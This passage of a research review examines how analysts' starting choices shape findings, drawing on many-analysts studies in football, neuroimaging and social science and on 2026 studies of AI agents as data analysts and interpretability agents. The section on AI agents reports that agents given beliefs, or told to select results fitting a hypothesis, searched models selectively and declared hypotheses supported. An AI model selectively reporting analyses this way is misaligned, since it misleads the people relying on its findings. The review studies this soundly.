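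These accounts may partly describe the same computation. A wave with period 10 has the same value for 6, 16 and 26, so it carries information about the last digit. A wave with period 100 changes more slowly and indicates a number's approximate size. A neuron that is active only when such a wave is high will respond to certain last digits or to a range of numbers, so it would look like one of Nikankin's heuristics. Kantamneni and Tegmark were also able to model the inputs to individual neurons with their helices, which fits this reading. The remaining dispute is whether the neurons together carry out a general method. Analysts will more easily see a common structure if they start with the representation of numbers, and separate rules if they start with single neurons.

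Lee and colleagues cite a related case from their earlier work with other researchers on a small transformer that multiplies multi-digit numbers. Its activations form one cluster per digit, so a separate direction can identify each digit. But the clusters also form a pentagonal prism, which sorts the digits by whether they are even or odd and by their remainder after division by 5. The separate directions correctly identify the digits but don't show this arrangement.

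### What else differs between published studies

Some of these disputes are better evidence than others of how the first analysis affects the result. The Othello comparison is the cleanest because both teams probed the same trained model, and changing the labels was enough to change the result. Yin and Steinhardt had to rerun both analyses on the same set of models before they could tell how much of the disagreement came from the metric. The addition studies by Kantamneni and Tegmark and by Nikankin and colleagues share two models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Anthropic, however, used a different model and a different tool, so its result cannot show which of the two made the difference.

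Researchers can disagree about a mechanism simply because they studied different models. In *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) note that most circuit studies examine a single model, often at a single point in its training. In one study they cite, the general mechanism stayed the same across model sizes and stages of training, but the neurons involved varied considerably. In another, the layers containing the most important attention heads changed with the network's random starting values. Two teams that find different components in different models may therefore both be right, in which case changing their first analysis would not make them agree.

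Evaluations also vary between studies, which Mueller and colleagues see as an obstacle to comparing methods. For example, Yin and Steinhardt disabled heads by replacing their outputs with averages, whereas *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) zeroed the contributions of the top 2% of heads in each layer. Yin and Steinhardt found much the same result with zeros and with outputs from other heads, so this choice probably matters little for their conclusion. Most comparisons between papers lack such a check.

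The order in which researchers worked is harder to recover. The first analysis in Nanda and colleagues' paper is a linear probe, but they had already used direct logit attribution, attention plots and patching. We know this only because Nanda also described the unsuccessful steps. Li and colleagues present probes as their first look inside Othello-GPT, but we can't tell from the paper whether they had tried something else before. An experiment that assigned analysts different starting points would avoid this problem.

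## Experiments with human analysts in other sciences

Scientists in several other fields have tested how much results depend on the analyst by running many-analysts studies, in which independent teams answer the same question with the same data. The organisers choose the question, recruit the teams, and usually keep the results private until every team has submitted an answer. Since the data are identical, any difference between the answers must come from what the analysts did.

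The teams in these studies chose their own methods, and the organisers did not assign them different first analyses. The results are therefore good evidence that analytic choices change conclusions, but only indirect evidence about the effect of the starting point. A few psychological experiments varied the starting point, but they tested students and chess players on much simpler tasks.

### Red cards in football

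In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to those with light skin. The data covered 2,053 players in the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain. For each player and referee, the data included the number of games they had shared and the number of red cards the player had received in them. Two raters who did not know the research question had scored the players' skin tone from photographs.

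The organisers expressed the answers as odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means that players with the darkest and lightest skin had the same odds of a red card, and the median answer of 1.31 means that the odds were 31% higher for the darkest. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, but this range exaggerates the disagreement somewhat because the two highest estimates were very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the highest ran from 0.11 to 78.66. The other 27 estimates lay between 0.89 and 1.71. Twenty teams found a statistically significant positive relationship and nine found no significant relationship, so someone who read only one of these analyses, picked at random, would have had a 31% chance of reading that there was no significant effect.

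The teams used different statistical models and adjusted for 21 combinations of other variables, such as a player's position, height or age. They had commented on one another's methods before submitting final results, which should have made their analyses more alike.

Silberzahn and colleagues tested whether differences among the analysts explained the spread in results. Teams with more statistical expertise disagreed among themselves about as much as the others. Team leaders' beliefs before seeing the data were not significantly related to their results, although 29 teams are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Analyses that other participants rated highly gave much the same typical result as analyses they rated lower. However, *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease* (Kowall et al., 2025), a many-analysts study in epidemiology, cites a reanalysis in which results were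 more similar where peers had more confidence in the methods. Researchers have since repeated the football study with AI agents as the analysts.

### Similar brain maps, different answers

Brain imaging can show at which stage analysts' answers diverge. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams brain scans of 108 people who had made decisions about risk. The teams tested nine yes-or-no hypotheses about whether activity in a particular brain region was related to a feature of the task, such as the size of a possible gain.

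No two teams chose the same workflow. For one hypothesis, 84% of the teams answered yes. Only about 6% did for each of three others, and between 21% and 37% did for each of the remaining five. On average, a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority.

A team first cleans the images and fits a statistical model at each of many thousands of small volumes in the brain. This produces a map with one number per volume, which measures how strongly activity there is related to the task. The team then sets a threshold, which has to be strict because so many tests will produce some high values by chance. The team answers yes if the values in enough of the region exceed the threshold.

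Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues found that answers varied considerably even among teams whose unthresholded maps were highly correlated. Suppose the threshold is 3.1 and the highest value in the region is 3.2 on one team's map and 3.0 on another's. The first team would answer yes and the second no, even if their maps were almost identical. When the organisers combined all the teams' maps, they found a significant consensus about which regions were active. The disagreement therefore came partly from turning a graded result into a yes or a no.

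Interpretability researchers take a similar step when they score a network's components and keep those above a cutoff as the circuit. Two teams could have nearly the same scores but publish different circuits. Comparing the scores would show how much the teams disagree, but only if both teams publish them. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, which compares the spread between analysts across several studies, leaves out the brain-imaging study because that study's main results were yes-or-no answers without effect sizes.

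### Immigration and support for social policies

Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) made the largest attempt to trace the spread in results back to particular decisions. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, they recruited 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams used figures on immigration in 31 countries and an international survey with six questions about the government's role in areas such as pensions and health care. They had to submit an analysis plan before running their models, and the organisers promised co-authorship to everyone who finished, whatever the results.

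Seventy-one teams produced numerical results from 1,253 models. About a quarter of the estimates were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, 17% were significantly positive, and the rest did not differ significantly from zero. Some teams drew separate conclusions for the two measures of immigration. Of the 89 conclusions, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it, and 12 were that the data could not test it. The teams submitted their plans in advance but still disagreed, since each could commit to a different reasonable plan.

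The organisers listed 166 decisions behind the models, including how to measure support, which countries to include and which type of regression to use. They analysed the 107 decisions that at least three teams had made. The parts of the research design they identified explained 2.6% of the variance in the estimates, and characteristics of the researchers, such as expertise and prior beliefs, explained at most another 1.2%. In total, 95.2% of the variance remained unexplained. The organisers could explain more of the variance between teams, but 82.4% of it remained unexplained, as did 80.1% of the variation in the teams' conclusions.

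These percentages are shares of a small amount of variation. Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023), in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes*, point out that 90% of the standardised estimates lay between −0.037 and 0.037. In that range, a one-standard-deviation difference in immigration went with a difference of at most 0.037 standard deviations in support. Most teams therefore found a tiny effect, and much of the apparent conflict was about whether it was distinguishable from zero.

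Each estimate follows from what a team did to the data, so the unexplained variance is not necessarily random. The organisers had too few teams to examine all 107 decisions and their combinations together. In 2,304 models they generated by computer, 23 known decisions explained just over 16% of the variance. Much of a decision's effect probably depends on the other decisions made with it, which a list of separate choices does not capture. Breznau and colleagues also suspect that many choices are so small that researchers follow standard procedure without noticing they have a choice.

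All the teams had begun by reproducing the numerical results of a widely cited earlier study of the same hypothesis, to get to know the data. This may have given them a shared idea of what a sensible model looks like, but the results cannot show whether it did, because every team did the exercise. The organisers also had a random half of the teams discuss the task online before their main analyses. This and the other assigned conditions explained little of the variation.

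### From chosen examples to a sample of published research

Organisers may choose questions on which they expect analysts to disagree, so a few famous cases could overstate the problem. Studies in ecology and across the social sciences provide broader evidence.

Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Same Data, Different Analysts*, recruited 174 teams to analyse two unpublished data sets in ecology and evolutionary biology. One question was whether young blue tits grow less when they have more siblings in the nest. The average effect was clearly negative, but individual estimates ranged from a strong negative effect to almost none, and a few were significantly positive. The other question was whether grass cover affects the number of eucalyptus seedlings. The average effect was close to zero, but about a third of the estimates were significant in one direction or the other. Teams with estimates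 far from the average had not chosen noticeably more unusual sets of variables, and reviewers had not rated their methods much lower.

*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) describes a reanalysis of 100 studies drawn from a stratified random sample of articles published between 2009 and 2018. The project team gave one claim from each study, with the original data, to at least five analysts. In total, 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses.

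The analysts' conclusions matched the original study's in 74% of the reanalyses. In 24%, the analysts found no effect or could not decide, and in 2% they found the opposite effect. For 34 of the 100 studies, all the analysts who tested the claim agreed with the original conclusion.

Effect sizes matched less often. The project measured them with Cohen's d, which for two groups is the difference between their averages in units of standard deviation. Only 34% of the new estimates were within 0.05 of the original, which is a strict tolerance, and 57% were within 0.20. The new effects also tended to be smaller, averaging 0.49 against 0.73 in the original papers. The original authors may have favoured analyses that gave larger effects, or the new analysts may have been inclined towards smaller ones.

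Experiments held up better than observational studies, perhaps because researchers who control how their data are generated have fewer choices to make afterwards. Interpretability researchers also control their inputs and can intervene on the network, which should help them. But they also have to choose the prompts, the metric and the units of analysis, so their experiments leave more choices open than a simple comparison of two groups.

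The analysts in this project could read the original article, including its methods. The organisers considered hiding the methods but feared this would also remove information needed to understand the claim. Aczel and colleagues acknowledge that the original analysis may have anchored some of the new ones, while other analysts may have tried to do something different. A comparison group that had never seen the original methods would have shown which tendency was stronger. The same comparison would be useful in interpretability, where later teams usually know the first published circuit before they begin.

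### Whether the teams answered the same question

Rohrer, Davey Smith and Munafò (2025), in *What can be learned when multiple analysts arrive at different estimates*, recount an objection to the football study. Critics argued that its question was vague and that the teams had therefore answered different questions. The objection comes from a 2021 reanalysis by two sociologists, who found at least four interpretations in the teams' reports:

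- Do players with darker skin get more red cards, whatever the reason?
- Do referees treat otherwise similar players differently because of their skin tone?
- Is skin tone among the variables that best predict red cards?
- What unusual results might unconventional methods turn up?

The first two questions need different analyses. Suppose that players with darker skin play in defence more often and that defenders get more red cards. An analyst who wants to know whether red cards differ by skin tone at all should leave position out of the model, while one who wants to know whether referees are biased should include it. Their estimates could differ even if both analyses are correct.

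The sociologists then kept to the question about bias and ran 486 models they considered reasonable for it. All gave an odds ratio above 1, with a median of 1.28. The standard deviation was 0.06, compared with 0.45 among the original teams. More than half of this reduction comes from the two extreme teams, since the original standard deviation is about 0.18 without them. The remaining reduction is still substantial, but it probably also reflects that two people wrote all 486 models, with the same data preparation and without the coding errors that separate teams might make. The sociologists accept that their method misses this kind of variation.

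In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, Engzell (2023) made a similar objection to the immigration study. Its teams could combine several measures of immigration with six measures of support, so in his view they tested several hypotheses. In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) agreed that researchers should specify hypotheses carefully but defended the design. They wanted to reproduce a common situation in the social sciences, in which researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it, rather than find the best test of the hypothesis. The sociologists who criticised the football study partly concede this point, since they find many published articles also leave the question vague.

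Vagueness does not seem to fully explain why analysts disagree, since more precise instructions do not always bring their results closer together. In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, Huntington-Klein and Portner (2025) had 146 teams estimate the effect of a policy three times, first with few constraints, then with a shared research design, and finally with the same design and data that the organisers had already cleaned. The interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the estimates, was 3.1 percentage points in the first round. It rose to 4.0 with the shared design, largely because teams did not follow the instructions exactly, and fell to 2.4 with the cleaned data. Much of the disagreement therefore came from preparing the data, a step that published papers often describe only briefly.

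The project led by Aczel is also evidence that vague questions don't explain all of the disagreement between analysts. Its organisers chose only claims they could link to a single statistical test in the original article, but about a quarter of the reanalyses still reached a different conclusion. The critics are probably right about much of the spread in the football study, but a clearer question would not have removed all of it.

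Interpretability questions can be vague in the same way. Suppose one team measures the logit difference between Mary and John, and another measures Mary's probability. They could find different circuits without contradicting each other, because the logit difference doesn't measure whether the model chooses a name or a pronoun.

### First hypotheses and familiar solutions

In *A Hypothesis Is a Liability*, Yanai and Lercher (2020) gave students made-up data on the body mass index of men and women and the number of steps each person took in a day. A plot of the two variables showed a gorilla. Some students received three hypotheses to test, for instance that men and women differ in their average number of steps, and could also report anything else they noticed. The others were asked only what they could conclude from the data.

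Of the 19 students with hypotheses, 5 noticed the gorilla, compared with 9 of the 14 without. This is close to a direct test of whether a starting point narrows what people find, because the researchers assigned the starting point at random. But with only 33 students, the result is fragile. If one fewer student in the second group had noticed the gorilla, the difference would not have been significant at the usual 5% level.

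The experiment also does not show why the students missed the gorilla. One can compare two averages or calculate a correlation without plotting the data, and anyone who skips the plot cannot see the gorilla. The hypotheses may therefore have changed which analysis the students ran first without making them less attentive to a plot in front of them. This possibility is at least as relevant to interpretability, since direct logit attribution also reduces a lot of information to a few numbers. Felin and colleagues objected in the same journal that nobody observes data without some expectations, so the experiment did not really compare having a hypothesis with having none. That is a fair objection to the paper's title, but the two groups started with different instructions, and the difference in what they found still needs explaining.

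In *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) asked strong chess players to find the shortest win in a position with two ways to force checkmate. One was a well-known pattern that took five moves, and the other was less familiar but took three. The players quickly saw the familiar pattern and then tended to miss the shorter one. When the researchers changed the position so that the familiar pattern no longer worked, players of similar strength found the shorter solution, so it was not too hard for players at that level.

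The players said, apparently sincerely, that they were looking for a better solution after finding the first one, but their eye movements showed that they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the familiar pattern. Advice to keep an open mind may therefore do little to help a researcher whose first plot has suggested a mechanism, since they may feel open-minded while examining the same few components.

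In *Inflexibility of Experts*, a companion paper from the same year, the three researchers estimated that the familiar solution lowered experts' performance to the level of players about three standard deviations weaker. The effect was smaller for the strongest players. The groups were small, and because the researchers composed the positions to contain a tempting solution, the results do not show how often such positions occur in ordinary play. Chess players also work alone for minutes, while a research team has months, colleagues and reviewers.

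Neither experiment involved a neural network or followed people long enough to see whether they would have corrected themselves. Still, the experiments make it plausible that a starting point can narrow a search.

### Why agreement can hide an error

Many-analysts studies measure disagreement between analysts. *Toward a more credible assessment of the credibility of science*, a discussion of the method, says its central idea is that more variation in the results means more uncertainty about the answer. This works for choices that analysts make differently, but a choice they all share adds nothing to the variation, however much it distorts the result.

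Statisticians measure the error of a set of estimates by taking the difference between each estimate and the true value, squaring it, and averaging the squares. This mean squared error has two parts:

mean squared error = variance + bias²

The variance measures how far the estimates are from their average, and the bias is the distance from that average to the true value. Analysts can calculate the variance from their estimates alone, but they need to know the true value to calculate the bias.

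Suppose the true value is 10. A default setting gives an estimate of 14 and an alternative setting gives 10. The analysts agree on everything else. The table shows what happens as more of them use the default.

| Analysts using the default | Average estimate | Variance | Bias² | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 10.4 | 1.44 | 0.16 | 1.60 |
| 50% | 12.0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 8.00 |
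| 90% | 13.6 | 1.44 | 12.96 | 14.40 |
| All | 14.0 | 0 | 16.00 | 16.00 |

As more analysts use the default, the error grows steadily, but the variance rises and then falls back to zero, because analysts agree perfectly when all of them use the default, just as they do when none of them does. If a field moved from an even split to universal use of the default, its disagreement would disappear while its error doubled. If the default were the better setting, the error would fall instead, but the variance would change in the same way.

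*Consensus-based guidance for conducting and reporting multi-analyst studies* advises that convergent results should increase confidence in the stability of a conclusion. That is right, since stability concerns whether other analysts would reach the same conclusion, but convergence does not establish that the conclusion is true.

The football study contains a possible example. The data recorded how many games a player had played under each referee but not how many minutes, although a player can only get a red card while on the pitch. All 29 teams therefore used the number of games. The sociologists who reanalysed the data calculated that a missing variable only weakly correlated with skin tone and red cards (about 0.1 and 0.05) would be enough to make their result insignificant. They thought it fairly likely that missing variables such as minutes played explained the apparent bias. Their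 486 models agreed closely but may all have been wrong in the same direction.

Defaults can also be specific to one institute. Kowall and colleagues noticed that the only two analysts in their study who used a certain regression model worked at the same institute, and suggest that institutional traditions may influence such choices. The habit was visible because analysts elsewhere made other choices, and it could have gone unnoticed if all the participants had come from that institute.

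Interpretability researchers often share tutorials, software and metrics, so their agreement may make them seem to know more than they do. For example, the groups that studied modular multiplication using the Fourier transform for addition all saw the same misleading pattern, so a many-analysts study among them would have found little disagreement.

Organisers can reveal the effect of a shared default by assigning some analysts to an alternative. In the example above, moving a tenth of the analysts away from a universal default raises the variance from 0 to 1.44 and shows a difference of 4 between the two groups. The difference shows that the setting matters, but organisers need data with a known answer to tell which group is right. *Reproducibility of findings in modern PET neuroimaging* reports a step in this direction, in which teams analysed simulated brain scans and still got different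 results. Organisers who create the data can measure bias as well as variance, including bias from a choice that every team made.

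## AI agents as analysts

In the studies below, an AI agent is a language model that can write and run code, read the results and decide what to do next. Such an agent can carry out a whole analysis by itself, so a many-analysts study no longer needs dozens of volunteers. An earlier study in finance took 343 researchers about 27 years of combined work. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) repeated its design with 150 agents in about 25 hours for $1,558.

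Agents also allow experiments that are impractical with people. Organisers can rerun the same agent with one sentence of its instructions changed, or give the same instructions to a different model. They can log every analysis an agent tries, including those it discards, while a human team usually submits only its final one. Organisers could also assign different first analyses, but the 2026 studies varied the model and the instructions instead. Those studies therefore only come close to testing whether a starting point narrows a search.

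### Beliefs and instructions

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran agents almost 5,000 times on three datasets: the football data on red cards, a trial of AI coding assistance, and American election surveys. They told every agent which quantity to estimate, so different readings of the question could not explain disagreements. The agents still chose how to clean the data, what to adjust for and which statistical model to fit. On the election data, estimates ranged from negative to positive even among runs that passed a validity check.

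The team combined four language models with five framings of the task. One framing was neutral, one called the hypothesis implausible and one called it plausible. Another asked the agent to look for supporting analyses within normal practice, and the last openly encouraged it to keep trying analyses until one supported the hypothesis. An AI auditor read the full transcript of each run and rejected 34% overall, ranging from 21% under the "implausible" framing to 57% under the strongest encouragement. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the strongest encouragement than under the "implausible" framing, depending on the dataset. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the difference but did not remove it. Calling the hypothesis plausible rather than implausible had a modest effect.

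Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that a belief alone could matter more than this. They gave each agent one of two opposing beliefs about a disputed question, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state or whether coffee is good for health, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds, using the results so far to choose the next ten models. It then picked one model as its final report. With four questions, two beliefs per question and 20 agents for each combination, the study produced 160 reports.

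Miao and colleagues compared the agents' results on immigration with those of 42 human teams that had declared a position and analysed the same survey. The average estimates of the pro- and anti-immigration teams differed by 0.028, while those of the two groups of agents differed by 0.020, or 72% of the human gap. The researchers then shuffled the data so that immigration had no real connection to attitudes. The two groups of agents still differed by 0.008, which must have come from the agents' choices because the right answer was now zero.

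An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 reports (86%), and the gaps above come only from reports that passed. People with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field also reviewed 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers for each. For 31 of them, a majority found no major error, although the reviewers often disagreed. They saw a summary of the chosen model but not the search that led to it. Such a review can catch a bad analysis, but it can't detect when an agent chose a reasonable analysis from 100 because it suited the assigned belief.

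In the study's logs, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results on all four questions in the first round. Their results diverged over the next nine rounds, and the gap widened again when the agents chose what to report. In one case, two agents fitted almost the same simple regression and saw mostly negative effects of immigration. The anti-immigration agent recorded a consistent negative effect, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries had distorted the result and planned models that would adjust for them. Starting similarly therefore did not commit the agents to the same conclusion, and how they read the first results seems to have mattered more. But Miao and colleagues did not assign different first analyses, so their experiment cannot show what another one would have led to.

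*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result on the same immigration question. The team ran two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, 20 times each, then repeated the runs with an opening line that gave the agent a strong anti-immigration belief. The average estimate hardly moved, from −0.008 to −0.007 for both agents. Differences in procedure may explain why the two studies disagree. Alizadeh and colleagues' agents had to write a plan before running anything and then follow it, which left them little room to react to results. The team also averaged over all the statistical models in a run, while Miao and colleagues took the one model that each agent had selected. However, the two studies also used different language models, and neither tested whether procedure explains the disagreement.

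Alizadeh and colleagues also gave the agents a blunter instruction, to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code then declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2, while Codex went only from 3 to 5. Claude Code's estimates changed little, so comparing estimates alone would have missed the change in its conclusions.

### Defaults that come with the model

Gao and Xiao gave AI agents ten years of trades and quotes for a fund that tracks a US stock index, and asked them to test six hypotheses, including whether the market had become more efficient. A hundred agents used Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and 50 used its Opus 4.6, all with the same software and instructions.

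In an efficient market, past price changes do not predict later ones, and there are several accepted ways to measure this. Of the Sonnet agents, 87% chose autocorrelation, the correlation between successive price changes. All of the Opus agents chose the variance ratio, which compares how much prices vary over longer and shorter intervals. The two measures are closely related. If ρ is the autocorrelation between one interval and the next, the variance ratio over two intervals is

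variance ratio = (variance over two intervals) / (2 × variance over one interval) = 1 + ρ

Autocorrelation and the variance ratio can give very different trends. If the autocorrelation ρ falls from 0.02 to 0.01, it halves, while the variance ratio falls by about 1%, from 1.02 to 1.01. Smaller choices also mattered. Among the agents that used autocorrelation, those that took absolute values found a median increase of 1.6% a year, and those that kept the sign found a decrease of 0.6%. Someone who ran only Opus agents would have seen them all choose the same type of measure and might have thought there was no choice to make.

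Gao and Xiao found a similar split over how to measure trading volume. Of the 150 Claude agents, 60 measured it in shares, compared with 34 of 35 Codex agents in a follow-up. Among the Claude agents, volume fell by a median of 4.6% a year in shares but rose by 6.1% in dollars, so whether the median trend was up or down depended on the default measure.

The agents also shared a default across models. All 150 fitted a trend line by least squares, and none used relative changes, although 58% of the human teams in the original study had. The instructions asked for an average change per year, which may have encouraged the trend line. Chance alone is unlikely to explain why no agent used relative changes. If each agent had independently had even a 2% chance of using them, the probability that at least one would have done so is about 95%.

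Letting agents read other agents' work did not resolve their disagreements in a sensible way. After receiving written reviews from other agents, 42% changed a measure, but the spread of estimates stayed about the same. Reading the five top-rated reports then led 71% of the agents using autocorrelation to switch to the variance ratio, which those reports had used. Among agents measuring volume, 87% of those that had counted dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao attribute the changes to imitation, since the agents gave no analytical reason for switching in opposite directions.

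To look for habits, Alizadeh and colleagues coded 174 possible decisions in each agent's models and in 342 models from 20 of the human teams that had studied immigration. Of these decisions, 26 appeared in at least half of the models in each of the three groups. Another 32 appeared in human models but in none by either agent, including the use of data from six Eastern European countries and a family of methods that infer an underlying attitude from several survey answers. Only four decisions were common in both agents' models and rare in the human ones. One was adjusting for national income per person, which every agent model did but only 8% of human models did.

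The figure of 32 is probably too high. A program coded the agents' decisions by searching their files for patterns, and some of its zero counts conflict with other findings. It found no agent model that included both the share of immigrants in a country and the yearly inflow, although Alizadeh and colleagues describe this combination as Claude Code's usual choice. It also found no Codex model that used Hungary, Poland or Latvia, yet classified about 4% of Codex's models as covering at least three Eastern European countries. The prompt included an instruction to focus on advanced welfare states, which may explain some of the missing countries.

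Comparisons between the two agents are somewhat more reliable, because the same program coded both. The similarity score in the last row is 1 when two models make all the same decisions.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that used least-squares regression | 70% | 95% |
| Runs that used logistic regression | 70% | 0% |
| Share of immigrants and yearly inflow in the main model | Together | Separately |
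| Average number of models per run | 53 | 18 |
| Median similarity between two of the agent's own models | about 0.45 | 0.70 |

The humans' models had a median similarity of about 0.45, so Claude Code's were about as varied and Codex's were more alike. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that agents do not generally make research more uniform, and the overall figures support this. But an agent can vary its models a great deal and still rarely depart from its preferred options on a particular choice. Both this study and Gao and Xiao's give direct evidence of such preferences. Gao and Xiao's comparison of Sonnet and Opus is cleaner, because Claude Code and Codex differ in their software as well as their language models.

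### An agent that explains circuits

When the task is interpretability, the people who build the agent may choose its defaults for it. The agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* runs on Claude Opus 4.1. It receives the components of a circuit that human researchers have already found and has to work out what each one does. Its tools are the logit lens, activation patching and attention patterns. Its instructions already contain logit-lens and attention results for ten prompts, so every investigation has the same opening analysis. The agent then repeats a loop:

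1. It examines the latest results.
2. It writes down several hypotheses that could explain them.
3. It designs experiments to test the hypotheses, often with new prompts, and states the purpose of each.
4. A separate program runs the experiments and returns the results.

The loop ends when the agent gives a final description of the component, after an average of 4.5 rounds and 14 tool calls. The instructions require the agent to use patching so that it does not rely on correlations alone. Claude then groups components whose descriptions suggest the same function.

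The team tested the agent on six published circuit analyses. Another language model, GPT-5, read each of the agent's descriptions and matched it to one of the published ones. The agent came fairly close to the human researchers by this measure. But a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and answered in one step also came fairly close, which suggests the score depends little on how well a system investigates.

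Agreement with published explanations is also weak evidence because the model may have seen them in training. When the team asked Claude about the circuit for indirect object identification without letting it run experiments, it listed individual heads and their roles. During the analysis, it had never mentioned recognising the task and mostly did not use the original paper's terms, so its prior knowledge would have been easy to overlook. For at least one other circuit, Claude did not recall the findings but could guess a mechanism similar to the published one from the task.

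To find out whether the agent used its evidence at all, the team mixed the real results with randomly shuffled ones:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Accuracy dropped substantially only when α exceeded 0.7. The drop means memory cannot explain all of the agent's accuracy, because an agent relying only on memory would have done just as well with shuffled results. The stable accuracy at lower values is harder to interpret, because the agent may have relied on memory or may still have detected the pattern despite the noise.

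Published explanations can also be wrong or incomplete. Earlier researchers had described one attention head in Pythia-160M, a small language model, as attending to the previous token. The agent did not find this consistently, and when the team checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. If the agent were scored on how well its answers match published explanations, it would lose points for noticing this discrepancy.

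Human researchers produced the published explanations with much the same tools as the agent uses, so scoring the agent against those explanations rewards it for running the same default analyses. An agent that found a mechanism the researchers had missed would score lower. The agent in this test also studies only components that people have already selected, so it cannot find any that they left out.

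The team proposes an additional test that needs no published explanation. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output, so heads in a well-chosen group should be more interchangeable with one another than with other heads. They scored groupings for five of the tasks on a scale from −1 to 1. The human groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18. An agent could outscore the published grouping on this test by finding a better one. The test does not check the agent's descriptions of the heads, so an agent could group the heads correctly and still be wrong about what they do.

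### Searching for one feature among 131,072

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) sets a narrower task that does not involve matching written explanations. An agent receives a concept, such as Portuguese or tax filing, and has to find the direction that best represents it in a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 learned directions, usually called features. The autoencoder takes as input the activations of Gemma-2-9B-IT, a language model from Google. The agent writes short texts and either looks up which features are most active on them or measures particular candidates. It can repeat this as often as it wants within an hour before submitting one feature.

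The score is the average of three parts. "Rank" measures how prominently the feature is active, relative to a reference feature chosen by experts, on texts that express the concept. "Activation" measures how well the feature separates these texts from others, including misleading ones such as English texts about Portuguese. "Steering" measures whether adding the feature's direction to the model's activations makes the model write about the concept or, for a language, in that language. Ten models attempted each of 20 tasks three times. The expert features scored 85.56 overall, and the best agent, Kimi K3, scored 65.82.

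Averages per task show how differently the agents searched:

| Agent | Texts written | Features tested | Searched for more candidates after testing | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 38.9 | 32.0 | 17% | 65.82 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.6 | 80.2 | 62% | 65.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51.2 | 13.6 | 37% | 65.04 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.4 | 67.3 | 88% | 59.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 115.1 | 20.2 | 65% | 57.28 |

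GPT-5.6 Sol wrote many varied texts but tested few features, while Opus 5 compared many features on fewer texts. Kimi K3 rarely looked for new candidates once it had begun testing. Opus 5 tested about six times as many features as Sonnet 5, but the top three scores are within a point of one another, which is less than the typical variation between Kimi K3's runs. A wider search therefore did not reliably produce a better result. There is a hint of narrowing in the logs. Sonnet 5 often had the expert feature among its first search results but overlooked it without testing it directly. It still submitted the expert feature about as often as Opus 5, which usually tested it first.

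How well the agents interpreted their own results also mattered. For the concept "cat", Opus 5 found a feature that was strongly active on sentences about cats. It then tried "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", saw strong activity again, and correctly concluded that the feature detected the letters rather than the animal. For Portuguese, the same model wrote a suitable English comparison and measured more activity on the English text (4.50) than on the Portuguese text (3.81), but submitted the feature anyway.

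The best agent score on Activation was 92.91, close to the experts' 98.92, but the best on Steering was only 31.47, against the experts' 57.75. During the search, the agents could measure only which texts activated a feature, not its effect on the model's output, so this pattern is what one would expect if the available analysis narrows a search. That may not be the whole explanation, because the benchmark's makers also chose many of the expert features by the texts that activated them. Tan and colleagues also used the evaluation texts to construct the expert baseline, while the agents never saw them, so the difference in overall scores probably exaggerates the agents' weakness.

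### Wider searches and inherited habits

Agents can widen a search because they can do tedious work quickly. In the immigration study, every plan by Claude Code and Codex proposed comparing different sources for the immigration figures, but none of the sampled human plans did. When studying indirect objects, the circuit agent in the *Pitfalls* study planned to replace "gave" with other verbs and people with companies, to check whether a head responded to giving, to names or to grammatical roles. Human researchers often skip such variations because each one takes time.

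Running more analyses does not always produce more kinds of analysis, however. Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 immigration models that had passed review, built by agents with opposing and neutral starting beliefs. About 80% of the human teams' reported models used methods that also appeared in this collection. The other fifth or so used methods absent from it, though agents may have tried them in models that failed review. Further runs of the same agents would mostly repeat the methods they already prefer.

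Mixing models helps only with defaults that differ between them, such as autocorrelation and the variance ratio. Bertran and colleagues warn that language models may inherit common blind spots from their training data. Agreement among agents would hide these, as it does among people.

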